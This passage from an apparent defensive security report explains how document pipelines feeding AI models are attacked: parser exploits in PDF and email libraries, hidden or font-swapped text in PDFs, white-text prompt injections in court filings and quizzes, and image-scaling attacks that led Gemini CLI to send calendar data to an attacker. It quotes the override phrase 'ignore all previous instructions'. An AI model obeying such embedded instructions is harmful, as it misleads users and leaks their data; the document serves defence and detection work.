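Libraries built to prepare documents for language models have had similar flaws. One of them, Unstructured, can read saved Outlook messages. Before version 0.18.18, it wrote each attachment to disk under the name the sender had given it. A file name can include "../", which means "go up one folder", so the sender could choose where the attachment was saved. Corgea's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* gives the example of the folder for scheduled jobs, whose contents the computer would later run as commands. The flaw worked only if a developer had turned on attachment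 processing, but anyone building a pipeline for emailed invoices would have good reason to do so. OSV's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) also scores this flaw 9.8.

The text extractor pdfminer.six loads character tables from pickle files, a Python format that can run code as it loads. NVD's *CVE-2025-64512 Detail* explains that a malicious PDF could point the extractor to a different pickle file. The attacker still had to put that file somewhere the extractor could reach, which may be easy if the pipeline saves every attachment to a predictable folder. The developers released a fix in November 2025, but *CVE-2025-70559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, calls it incomplete. Anyone who had updated in November had to update again at the end of December.

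Companies need to install software updates promptly, but these cases show why they shouldn't rely on updates alone. Intake checks can keep some malicious files from reaching software with a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

### Size limits and file types

The Australian and New Zealand governments publish rules for files entering their networks, and a company can use these rules as a checklist too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) applies almost all of its file-filtering rules even to non-classified systems. New Zealand's equivalent, GCSB's *Content Filtering*, makes several of them mandatory for classified systems and recommends them for other systems.

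A limit on file size takes the least computation to check, because the intake software can count bytes without interpreting them. The limit stops a sender from tying up the scanner with enormous files. Archives such as ZIP files need further limits, since a small archive can unpack into a huge amount of data. Both governments want the filter to unpack archives under caps on computing resources and to check every file inside. If an archive exceeds the caps, the GCSB wants the filter to block it and alert an administrator.

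A size limit misses small files that grow when software reads them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31247* (2026) describes such an attack on Docling, another library that prepares documents for AI, using nested XML entities. Suppose one entity stands for "ha", and each of nine more stands for ten copies of the entity before it. The last one then stands for a billion copies of "ha", or 2 gigabytes of text, although the file is only about a kilobyte. In October 2026 the flaw database cve.yack.one listed a simpler version, in which a tiny document declares a table cell that spans an enormous number of rows or columns. Docling's own time limit didn't interrupt the conversion. Something outside the parser therefore needs to enforce the caps, such as an operating system that stops any process that uses too much memory.

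The next check compares the file's type with a list of allowed types. The sender chooses the file's extension, so the filter also has to read the opening bytes, which usually identify the real format. This catches a program renamed "invoice.pdf". A short list also reduces the number of parsers that strangers can reach. An invoice mailbox that accepted only PDFs would have rejected the Outlook messages that exploit Unstructured and the patent files that exploit an external-entity flaw in Docling (Red Hat Bugzilla, 2026), which is the same kind of flaw as Tika's.

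The Tika attack would have passed this check, because it arrives in a real PDF. The opening bytes are also not always enough to identify a file's format, since an attacker can build one file that is valid in two formats. SafeDocs produced PolyFile, a tool that identifies such files, as well as files that look different in different viewers.

A format check is more thorough because it compares the whole file with the format's specification. Bratus recommends treating every deviation as fatal and finishing all the checks before any other code uses the data. He also wants developers to generate the checking code automatically from a formal description of the format, because people who write parsers by hand forget checks. This is good advice for a new format, but it is harder to follow for PDFs from hundreds of suppliers, some of whom use old accounting software that produces slightly malformed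 files. A strict check would hold up their invoices every month. It also might not stop the Tika attack, because the XML specification allows external entities.

None of the checks that look inside a file work if the file is password-protected. The Australian Signals Directorate requires agencies to decrypt such files so that the filter can examine them, and to block any file that the filter can't inspect.

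### Malware scans and active content

A malware scanner looks for patterns from known attacks. It works well when criminals send the same malicious file to thousands of companies, which is probably the most common threat to an invoice mailbox. Both governments recommend using several scanning engines, since one may detect a file that another misses.

Scanners are weaker against new attacks. The PDF in the Tika attack needs only a form and an address, not a virus, so a scanner would have to have a rule for that trick. Opening the file in a sandbox and watching what happens won't necessarily help either, because an exploit for Tika may do nothing in the sandbox's PDF viewer.

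Software can also remove active content, meaning parts of a file that can run, such as macros in Word documents and JavaScript in PDFs. The two governments call this sanitisation. It stops attacks that need those parts, including new ones, but misses exploits in fonts and images. It stops the Tika attack only if the tool also removes XFA forms.

Bratus goes further and says high-assurance systems should avoid input sanitisation. He objects to software that scans for a few known bad sequences and "fixes" them, because the fix can turn a harmless input into a harmful one. For instance, if a filter deletes the word "script" wherever it finds it, an attacker can write "scrscriptipt", and deleting the middle leaves "script". The objection has less force against a tool that reads the whole file and writes a new one. The GCSB rates sanitisation as less secure than converting the file to another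 format, but recommends it where conversion isn't suitable.

### Rebuilding the file in a simpler format

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) software extracts the useful information from a file and builds a new file from it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) explains that the company's software copies what it can extract and drops the rest, including any embedded file that it can't convert. The software doesn't try to detect malicious content, so it keeps a malformed font or a hidden script out of the new file even if the attack has never been seen before.

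CDR is the strongest of these intake checks against file exploits, but evidence of how well it works is limited. The vendor Everfox promises output "completely free from malicious content". *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from the vendor Glasswall, describes a British agency that imported terabytes of files within days, but doesn't give the number of hostile files before or after CDR. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) says more cautiously that conversion can destroy "most" malicious active content, and recommends it for data entering classified systems.

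Rebuilding also has drawbacks. A digital signature on a PDF covers its exact bytes, so rebuilding the file invalidates the signature, and the pipeline has to verify it beforehand. Some European suppliers attach an XML copy of the invoice data to the PDF so that accounting software can read it directly, and a CDR tool may drop that copy. According to the GCSB, some formats, such as XML, do not benefit from conversion.

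A more serious problem is that the converter has to parse the hostile file. Both governments suggest converting PDFs to plain text, which is what Tika does. A company that had followed this advice with a vulnerable version of Tika would have exposed the flaw to every incoming file. Malware scanners and format checkers carry the same risk because they also have to parse the file.

### Checking a file without trusting the checker

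Running the converter on an isolated machine limits what an attacker gains by taking it over, but the converter's output still needs checking. The NCSC's pattern for safely importing data adds that check. As Glasswall summarises it, the system converts a complex file into a simple format, verifies the simple format, and prevents active code from running at the destination.

For the printing firm's invoice, the simple format could be a plain grid of pixels. A converter opens the PDF on an isolated machine that has no network connection, no company data and a cap on memory. It draws the page and sends the pixels through a narrow one-way link to a separate verifier. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high. At three bytes per pixel, that makes

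1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes.

The verifier checks that the width and height are within limits and that exactly the number of bytes those dimensions require has arrived. It needs no other check, since every possible byte is a valid amount of red, green or blue. Another program then builds a new PDF from the pixels, and ordinary software opens only the new PDF.

This works because the verifier never handles the PDF. A PDF parser can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but a program that multiplies three numbers and counts bytes is short enough for someone to check completely. Everfox does the verification in hardware, so there is no verification software to exploit.

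The simple format has to be really simple. Glasswall converts files to XML, among other formats, and the Tika flaw shows the harm an unsafe XML parser can do. An XML verifier should therefore reject all external entities and, as the GCSB advises, check each document against a strict schema, which lists the elements it may contain. Glasswall also warns about "data wrapping", in which an organisation puts the original PDF inside a simple envelope and unwraps it on the other side. The verifier then checks only the envelope, and the PDF arrives unchanged.

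An attacker who controls the converter can still make it send a well-formed picture of a different invoice. This gains the attacker little on their own invoice, because they could have written anything on it. It would be much worse if the converter stayed under the attacker's control and changed the account number on the next supplier's invoice. To prevent this, Everfox can start a separate process for each item, so that nothing in memory carries over. A company without special hardware can do something similar by deleting the converter's virtual machine after every file.

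Isolation helps with all the flaws described above, while a file-size limit would have stopped none of them.

| Flaw | Effect of accepting only PDFs | Effect of an isolated parser, deleted after each file |
|---|---|---|
| Tika: external address in a PDF form | None | Network requests fail, and only files on the isolated machine are readable |
| Unstructured: attachment name that chooses a folder | Stops the attack | Any overwritten files disappear with the machine |
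| pdfminer.six: PDF that makes the parser load a code file | Helps if the code file arrives as another attachment | The code runs, but finds no company data or network |
| Docling: tiny file that fills the memory | Stops the attack | Limits the damage if the machine also has a memory cap |

Digital Watch reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The replacement guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), treats cross-domain design as a way of managing risk along a whole flow of data and warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks. Separate hardware would be excessive for most invoice departments. A small verifier and a virtual machine with no network access would probably give them much of the benefit for much less money.

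### Blocking and quarantine

A file that fails a check should be blocked or quarantined, not returned to the sender or put in a shared folder. The Australian Signals Directorate requires agencies to block files that are malicious or that they can't inspect, and to quarantine suspicious ones until someone reviews them. The invoice mailbox, for example, would block a PDF that matches known malware and hold one with an unexpected script for review.

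The GCSB adds that the person who approves a suspicious file must not be its originator. If a clerk replies to the printing firm's email to ask whether the attachment is safe, and a criminal controls the firm's mailbox, the criminal will say yes. The GCSB also wants an accountable process for exceptions, since some blocked files will be legitimate. Without one, staff who need an invoice paid by Friday may bypass the filter.

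Quarantine also has to keep software from opening the file. A folder on a shared drive is a poor choice if the company's search tool indexes it or desktop computers preview its files, because indexing and previewing both involve parsing them.

Files that don't arrive by email need the same treatment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires agencies to scan files that people import by hand, such as from a USB stick, and to quarantine any that fail. In a company, files usually miss this scan when a clerk downloads an invoice from a supplier's website and saves it directly to the folder that the pipeline reads.

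### A clean file with a hostile page

An invoice can pass all of these checks and still carry an embedded instruction or a false account number. Rebuilding it from pixels removes text that no person could see, but CDR is meant to preserve what the page shows, so OCR will still read a visible instruction or a criminal's account number from the rebuilt invoice.

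## Hidden text, extraction and optical character recognition

Many pipelines read a PDF's text layer directly instead of running OCR on an image of each page. A person approving an invoice sees the page, but the model that filled in the payment fields may have received only the text layer. If the text layer contains a different account number from the page, the company can pay an account the person never saw.

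### How a PDF stores text

A PDF stores a page as drawing commands rather than lines of text. A command might be "go to this point and draw characters 36, 21 and 19 of this font". The font maps each number to a shape, called a glyph, which the PDF viewer draws.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes how a text extractor converts the numbers stored in a PDF into characters. The extractor first looks in the font for a table that maps each number to a character. If there is no table, it tries to work out the character from the glyph's name, and if that fails, it treats the number itself as a character code. A PDF can also attach replacement text to a whole phrase, and some extractors return this text instead of the characters on the page.

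PDFs can store extractable text separately from what appears on the page, which has several legitimate uses. Some fonts draw "fi" as a single joined shape, and a table mapping shapes to characters lets a search for "file" still find the word. Replacement text helps screen readers for blind people. Many scanners put invisible text over the picture of a page so that people can search it. But the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted text to match the page, so whoever makes the file can make them differ.

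### Ways the text layer can differ from the page

Liu and Ming built test files for 25 kinds of mismatch. Eleven of these add text that a person can't see. It may be the same colour as the background, fully transparent, too small to read, outside the edges of the page or underneath something else. Text can also be hidden by using a PDF drawing mode that paints nothing, or by putting it in a layer that the file switches off.

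Another three replace the text. The page shows ordinary characters, but the font's table or the replacement text gives different ones, so an account number could end in 41 on the page and 97 in the text layer. Three more change the reading order. A PDF can draw its text in any order, so an extractor that follows the file's order may match the prices in one column with the wrong items in another. The last eight involve fonts with unusual or missing information. The page still looks right, but extractors have to guess the characters, and their results differ.

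A filter that looks for invisible text can't detect replaced characters or a changed reading order, because both leave all the text visible on the page.

In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) replaced characters through fonts to get copied papers past the plagiarism detector Turnitin and to steer papers to chosen reviewers in a reproduction of a conference's assignment system. They also got Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, but not Google, to list documents under words that didn't appear on the page.

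Markwood and colleagues attacked services that had avoided OCR because it took too much computation. They proposed a check that needs less, running OCR once on each different character in a document's fonts. That is 100 to 2,000 characters, instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a whole paper. The check catches fonts that display a different character from the one stored in the text, but it misses white text in a normal font.

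### What commercial services extract

Liu and Ming ran their 25 test files through 16 PDF tools, and every tool returned the wrong text for at least 9 files. Of the ten tools that can both draw a page and extract its text, Adobe Acrobat got the fewest files wrong, with 9, and Google's PDFium got the most wrong, with 22. The other six tools, which prepare documents for language models and similar software, ranged from 10 files wrong for LlamaParse to 20 for the free library pypdf.

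In spring 2026, the researchers also submitted manipulated documents to seven commercial AI services with ordinary requests, such as to summarise them. They counted a manipulation as successful if the service repeated the attacker's version at least once in ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 of the 25 manipulations succeeded, depending on the service, most of them in at least eight of the ten attempts. When the researchers removed only the manipulation from each document, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's version.

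The same 15 manipulations worked on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though these models differ a lot in ability. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 21 worked through OpenAI's own interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The software that prepares the PDF for the model seems to matter more than the model. All of these models now have successors, but a newer model won't solve the problem if it receives the same wrong text.

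The attacker's text in these tests was a false claim, not an instruction. A model trained to ignore embedded instructions may still repeat a false claim, such as a wrong account number, because it doesn't look like an instruction.

### Hidden text in a courtroom and a quiz

In July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court with an instruction in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with the motion. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed odd white space on the page. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect. 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT, which decided against it. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

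*The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) reports that the judge ordered the plaintiff to file on paper from then on. Printing removes white text for the same reason rendering does. But the plaintiff pointed out to 404 Media that light grey text could survive printing and scanning.

Two lawyers in Brazil had tried something similar that May, in a labour court that did use AI. Lee and Wood describe how the court's system flagged the passage before the model processed the filing. The court fined the lawyers about US$16,000.

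A hidden request can change a model's output even when it doesn't look like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an algebra quiz with five visible questions and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical but had a sixth question in its text layer, along with several notes to AI models, including a request to identify themselves. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for both versions. Neither visibly followed the notes, but both solved the sixth question. Codex wrote in its answer sheet that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions.

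Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment can't give a failure rate, but it shows why a filter for suspicious wording isn't enough. The equivalent on an invoice would be a hidden line for another €900 of brochures. Its wording would be normal for an invoice and contain no instruction, so the only thing wrong with the line would be that it is hidden.

### Three ways to read one invoice

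Suppose a criminal controls the printing firm's mailbox and sends an invoice with three tricks. The first is an instruction in white text for the model to approve the invoice at once. The second is an account number that is the firm's real one on the page but the criminal's in the text layer. The third is a visible request at the bottom for the reader to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. The invoice number also contains a small, unclear 8, which is not part of the attack.

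A pipeline can extract the text layer, run OCR on a rendered picture of the page, or do both and compare the results.

| On the invoice | Text layer only | OCR of the page only | Both, compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text: "approve at once" | Reaches the model | Disappears | Flagged |
| Account number that differs in the text layer | Model gets the criminal's number | Model gets the firm's number | Flagged |
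| Visible request for the supplier list | Reaches the model | Reaches the model | Reaches the model, because both texts contain it |
| Unclear 8 | Correct | May become a 3 | May cause a false alarm |

OCR of the rendered page gives the model roughly what a person would see. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against a misleading text layer, provided the pipeline uses it for every document.

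OCR also adds reading errors. If it reads 99.9% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, the chance of reading a 22-character account number correctly is 0.999²² = 97.8%, so it gets about one account number in 46 wrong. Check digits in international account numbers catch most of these errors, but amounts and invoice numbers often have no check digits.

OCR can also read some text that people can't. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that the OCR program Tesseract could read almost-white text on a white page. Blurring the low-contrast parts of the picture before OCR reduces this problem. Some images are also designed to show different words after software resizes them.

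The image has to come from the original page. Zhang and colleagues' method of turning extracted text into an image serves a different purpose, and that image would include any hidden text that was extracted.

Some services render short documents but not long ones. Liu and Ming found that none of their 25 manipulations worked in Google's Gemini 3 web chat when the document had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages. They suspect that the service switches to text extraction to save money, and users get no notice of the change. Claude's app analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in longer ones, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*. An attacker could therefore add blank pages to an invoice so that the service reads only its text. A page limit at intake would prevent this, and few real invoices would exceed it.

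When a company sends a PDF straight to a model provider, the model usually receives both page images and extracted text, which the company has not compared. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that its API turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement. Developers can choose the level of detail in the page images, but OpenAI includes the extracted text at every setting.

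Giving the model an image of the page along with the extracted text doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fifteen manipulations worked through Anthropic's API, and Zhang and colleagues found that models mostly followed the text when it conflicted with an image. If a company wants its model to receive only what is visible on the page, it should render the pages itself and send only the images.

### Comparing the text layer with the page

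Unlike OCR alone, a comparison can reveal that the sender tried to hide something. The basic method has five steps:

1. Extract the text layer.
2. Render the page as a picture.
3. Run OCR on the picture.
4. Compare the two texts.
5. Flag any text that appears only in the text layer.

Text extraction returns "approve at once" from the criminal's invoice, but OCR doesn't, so the check flags those words. This works whether the attacker used white text, tiny type or an altered font, and it can also catch hiding tricks that the developer never thought of. The check can still accept an ordinary searchable scan, because the scan's invisible text matches what the image shows.

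The extraction step has to find all the text that the pipeline's own extractor would find. Murray notes that one common extraction tool ignores text outside the page's outer boundary, although ChatGPT could still read it. A comparison that used that tool would miss this text.

Comparing the two texts is difficult because OCR errors make them differ on many harmless pages. PhantomLint, a free tool written by Murray, therefore flags hidden text only if it also resembles an instruction. It divides the text layer into blocks and uses a small language model to compare each block with ten phrases, such as "recommend accepting this paper". If part of a block is similar in meaning to one of them, PhantomLint renders the area of the page where the block should appear and runs OCR on it. It then finds the words in the text layer that are missing from the OCR output, and reports those that overlap with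 the suspicious part.

Comparing a small area instead of the whole page helps detect hidden text when the same words appear visibly elsewhere. If "approve at once" were hidden in one place but also appeared visibly in a paragraph about approval rules, a whole-page comparison would find the words in both the extracted text and the OCR output and miss the hidden copy. A smaller area also requires less OCR.

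Murray tested PhantomLint on three sets of documents:

| Documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 26 artificial PDFs and web pages, covering nine ways of hiding text | Found the hidden instruction in all 26 |
| 119 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers | Found all 113 hidden instructions and flagged none of the 6 visible ones |
| 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, ICML 2025 | Flagged 3, all of them false alarms |

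The three false alarms amount to 0.092% of the conference papers. All came from OCR errors, two in text with non-English letters and one in very small print.

The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase also on PhantomLint's list of ten. A document with unusual wording would have been less likely to turn up in the search and less likely to trigger the tool. The test on conference papers measures only false alarms. ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none in the published versions. The writers may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

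PhantomLint also isn't designed for invoices. It ignores numbers when it looks for hidden words, so it would miss the criminal's account number. It would probably also miss a hidden line for brochures, because that doesn't resemble any of its phrases. It only checks whether words are missing from the picture, so it wouldn't detect that two columns of ordinary words had been swapped.

An invoice pipeline could fix much of this by also comparing the fields it will use. It would read the supplier, total and account number from both the text layer and the OCR text, and hold the invoice if the two versions differed. With OCR as accurate as in the example above, the account numbers would differ in about 220 of 10,000 harmless invoices. A clerk could settle most of these within a minute each by looking at the page image.

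The computation that deterred online services in 2017 is less of a problem for an invoice mailbox. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. Liu and Ming's simpler combination of rendering and OCR took just over 20 seconds per academic paper on a faster machine. At 20 seconds each, 10,000 invoices a month would take about 56 hours of computer time, and most invoices are much shorter than a research paper.

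### Looking for signs of hidden text in the file

A detector can save that time by examining the PDF's drawing commands for signs of hiding, such as text outside the page. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that does this in less than 0.3 seconds per file. It recognised all 25 of their manipulations, but they had written its rules for those 25, so this is weak evidence that it would recognise new ones.

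The scanner also gave high-confidence warnings about fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers checked 30 of these warnings and found nothing malicious. Most were triggered by fonts from ordinary typesetting software. They recommend the scanner for choosing which files need a closer look, not for blocking files by itself.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, instead trained a detector on examples. They generated 4,983 harmless one-page documents from 14 templates, including invoices and receipts. From these they made 29,322 PDFs, 9,774 with hidden instructions and 19,548 without. Some of these instructions were meant to make a model send out data or misuse its tools.

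The harmless files included matched copies, which were harmless variants of the documents that had received hidden instructions. Without these copies, a detector could score well by learning to recognise side effects of the program that produced the hostile files.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian used 23,766 files for training, 2,637 for validation and 2,919 for the final test. They kept all versions of each base document in the same set. If the detector had been trained on one version of an invoice and tested on another, it might have recognised the invoice instead of the attack.

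Their main detector combined information about the PDF's structure with its extracted text. Of the 2,919 test files, 973 were hostile. The detector caught 971 of them, missed 2 and wrongly flagged 78 harmless files. This gives an F1 score of 0.960. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged files that really are hostile:

precision = 971 / (971 + 78) = 0.926

recall = 971 / 973 = 0.998

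F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.960

An F1 score of 1 means no errors. A detector that flagged every file in this test would still score 0.5, because its recall would be 1 and its precision one third. The PDF's structure alone wasn't enough for good detection. Two models that used only structure scored 0.502 and 0.651, so the first was barely better than flagging every file.

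PromptGuard, Meta's detector of hostile text, received only the extracted text. It caught about 245 of the 973 hostile files (recall 0.252), and its F1 was 0.390. Its precision, calculated from these figures, was about 0.86, so missed attacks were a bigger problem than false alarms.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that extraction discards evidence, such as the position and colour of the text, before a detector like PromptGuard can use it. That is true, but it may not explain the whole difference between PromptGuard's results and those of their own detector. They trained their detector on files from the same generator as the test files, while PromptGuard had no such training.

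Another text-only model, called TF-IDF, got a perfect score, but the researchers rejected it as evidence. The model weights each word by how often it appears in a file and how rare it is in other files. The words it relied on most included parts of a fixed marker that the generator had put around every hidden instruction so that the researchers could check their own files. A real attacker wouldn't add this marker, so the score doesn't show whether the model can detect real attacks. The researchers removed the known markers from the text before the combined detector received it.

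They also compared each of the 973 hostile files with its matched copy. The combined detector scored the hostile file higher in every pair but classified only 95.9% of the 1,946 files correctly. That is about 80 errors, so nearly all of the 78 false alarms must have been on matched copies. The detector therefore wrongly flagged about 8% of the matched copies and almost none of the untouched originals.

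This makes it hard to predict the number of false alarms in a real mailbox. Over all the harmless test files, the false positive rate was 78 / 1,946 = 4.0%. In a month with 100 hostile files among 10,000, that rate would produce about 397 false alarms alongside 100 correct ones, and precision would fall from 93% to 20%. There would be far fewer false alarms if real invoices are more like the untouched originals, and about twice as many if they are more like the matched copies.

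The combined detector did worse on some kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. On acrostics, in which, for example, the first letters of successive lines spell out a message, it ranked the hostile file above its matched harmless copy only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. With instructions in tiny characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 when the test included all the harmless files. A hostile file could evidently score higher than its own copy without standing out from other harmless files.

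All the files were synthetic, and no attacker changed tactics in response to the detector. Real invoices come from hundreds of accounting programs, and some are scans, which the study didn't cover. Thienpreecha and Subramanian accept that their results don't show the detector would work in these conditions. For an invoice mailbox, comparing the text layer with the rendered page is probably the better main check, because it depends less on earlier examples of the trick.

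## Why a check covers only the version it examined

A check's result applies only to the exact version it examined, and every later conversion can create a version that nobody has checked. Before a model reads the printing firm's invoice, for example, software has unpacked the PDF, extracted or recognised its text, perhaps translated it, and cut it into pieces. A company that takes the case for early screening to mean that one check at intake is enough will overlook these later versions.

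### Checking before converting

MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of common mistakes in software. Its entry *CWE-179*, "Early Validation", describes software that checks an input and then changes it, so that something dangerous can appear after the check. *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize", covers the special case where the change is canonicalization, which means converting an input to one standard form. Software needs to do this because people can write the same file path or web address in several ways.

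Both entries use the same example. A program is supposed to open files only in a folder called /safe_dir/. It checks that the path a user types starts with "/safe_dir/", then converts the path to its standard form and uses it. An attacker types "/safe_dir/../", which passes the check because it starts with the right characters. But the conversion follows the ".." up one folder, which turns the path into "/", the top folder of the disk. The fix is to convert the path first and then check the result, so the program would reject "/".

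The conversion that creates the danger can itself be a safety measure, like the filter that turns "scrscriptipt" into "script". In another of MITRE's examples, a program rejects any folder name that contains "..", then deletes every "~", which turns ".~." into "..".

Developers still make the mistake of checking an input before converting it. CVELogic's *CWE-180* lists a June 2026 flaw in Kestra, a workflow automation platform, which did this when it checked file paths for "..". According to MITRE, most reported cases involve file paths, but the same mistake can occur wherever software checks its input. CIRCL's *CWE-179*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes the general pattern as a parser, then a check, then another parser. The attacker writes an input that passes the check, and the last parser turns it into something the check would have rejected.

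A document pipeline repeats this pattern several times, which is the best argument against screening only at the start. If the only search for embedded instructions runs on the arriving PDF, the model reads text that OCR, translation and other conversions produced after the check. Checking only at the end doesn't work either, because a file exploit attacks the first parser, and conversion can remove hidden text that would have revealed an attack.

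### A picture that changes when it shrinks

This can happen with images because AI services often shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. For *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), researchers at the security company Trail of Bits made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable instructions once a service had shrunk them.

In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps. The model followed the instructions in the shrunken picture and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Nobody had to confirm this, because the Zapier connection's default settings approved every tool call automatically. The attack also worked on Vertex AI with a Gemini model, Gemini's website, Gemini's API,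 Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product.

The attack is possible because a shrunken picture has fewer pixels, so software has to calculate each new pixel from several old ones. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has 2,480 × 3,508 pixels, or about 8.7 million. Halving its width and height leaves about 2.2 million, one for every four in the original. This alters fine detail and can turn it into a coarser pattern that wasn't visible before, which is also why a striped shirt shimmers on television. An attacker who works out how a particular service shrinks pictures can choose the fine detail so that the new pattern is text.

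A person who approves the picture may also be looking at the wrong version. Vertex AI Studio, where developers try out models, showed the full-size picture while the model received the scaled-down one.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a service has to alter a picture, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. The company doesn't recommend searching for a safer way to shrink pictures, since the attack isn't limited to the common methods. It considers the strongest defence a design in which text in a picture can't start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. For an invoice mailbox, a limit on page dimensions would help more than a preview, because nobody watches each file go through.

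Google reportedly replied that the attack depended on a user turning off safeguards, and it doesn't seem to have announced a fix for how pictures are shrunk. The Hacker News (2026) describes an April 2026 update to Gemini CLI that requires users to mark a folder as trusted before the tool reads configuration files in it. This blocks attacks that plant a hostile configuration file, but not attacks that use pictures. *Chameleon* (2025) found that resizing attacks still worked in December 2025 and suggested comparing each picture at several sizes.

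A year later, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured both the attack and a defence of that kind in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They made 300 pictures containing hidden text, each 512 pixels square, and asked four commercial models to describe them. When they shrank the pictures to 64 pixels square, the models reported text they had missed at full size in an average of 58.75% of cases, compared with 5.60% at 336 pixels square. When they put the pictures on web pages, two AI agents did what the attacker wanted in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for pictures from a simpler method.

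An invoice pipeline has no reason to shrink a page to 64 pixels, since that would make the invoice unreadable. However, 5.60% isn't an upper limit for a real service. Zhao and colleagues designed their pictures for the smallest size, while Trail of Bits tailored its pictures to how each product shrank them.

Blurring, compression and three other general-purpose filters made almost no difference to the attacks' success rate. Zhao and colleagues then built a detector that compares each picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the small ones. This reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. The detector rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with so small a sample, its actual false positive rate could still be about 4%. Because many attacks still got past the detector, avoiding resizing is better than relying on detecting its effects.

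### One check on the original and one on the final version

Comparing a check's verdicts before and after a conversion shows why a pipeline needs two checks. As before, write F(x) = 1 if a check accepts an input x and 0 if it rejects it. Let g(x) be the result of converting x. Even if the check is always right about the version it examines, the two verdicts can differ in either direction:

- F(x) = 1 but F(g(x)) = 0. The conversion created the danger, as when a harmless-looking picture shrinks and shows an instruction.
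- F(x) = 0 but F(g(x)) = 1. The conversion destroyed the evidence, as when rendering a page removes white text.

Checking only x misses the instruction in the shrunken picture, while checking only g(x) doesn't reveal that the sender hid white text in the invoice. The company therefore needs to check both the original and the final version that the model receives, with no conversion after the second check.

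The check on the original looks for evidence that conversion destroys, such as hidden text, unexpected scripts, or the structural information that the CrackedPDFs detector used. The check on the final version looks for embedded instructions in the exact words or picture the model will get. A check before conversion would be enough by itself only if conversion could never turn an input that passes into a dangerous one. A developer might be able to prove this for a very simple change, such as removing the spaces from an account number, but not for a translation by a language model.

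A pipeline can use a hash, a short value calculated from a document's exact bytes, to enforce the rule that no conversion happens after the final check. The final check stores the hash with its verdict. The program that calls the model recalculates the hash and sends the document only if the two match. This also catches stored documents that someone has edited since their last check.

The hash can't detect changes made after the document leaves the company. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider's servers may shrink a large page image before the model reads it. The company can reduce this risk by sending page images already within the provider's size limits, and it can ask whether the service makes any other changes.

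Decoding is the conversion most like the file-path example. Email programs send attachments as coded text, PDFs compress their contents, and web addresses can contain codes such as %3E for ">". MITRE lists a product that searched web addresses for forbidden characters before decoding them, so coded characters got through. A pipeline should decode everything before checking it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce something dangerous after the check. This order is harder to guarantee with a language model, since many models can read common codes without a separate decoding step. If an invoice contains a long coded string with no obvious purpose, holding it for review is safer than assuming the model can't read it.

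A text detector can check a scanned page only after OCR has converted it to text, and the result covers only that text. If the model receives the page image instead, it may read words that OCR missed. A company that sends page images to the model therefore needs a check that examines images, or it should treat the OCR check as only partial protection.

Translation can turn an instruction that a detector can't recognize into one that any model can follow. Suppose the printing firm is in Poland and the detector handles only English. A Polish instruction passes the check on the original, and the translator then turns it into English for the field-extraction model. The pipeline therefore has to check the English version. If the translator is a language model, the Polish instruction could also manipulate it, so the pipeline needs a detector that handles Polish before translation too. For the same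 reason, the translating model shouldn't have any tools.

Summarising can pass on an attacker's request without the wording that would have revealed the attack. An invoice might tell any AI system to ignore its instructions and approve payment to a new account. A model could summarise this as "The supplier asks for prompt payment to its new account". A detector would probably accept the summary, because suppliers do send such requests. Here a check on the original is more likely to catch the attack. The summary should also keep the invoice's provenance label. Otherwise, later stages may treat the text as trusted because the company's own model wrote it, even though the request came from the supplier.

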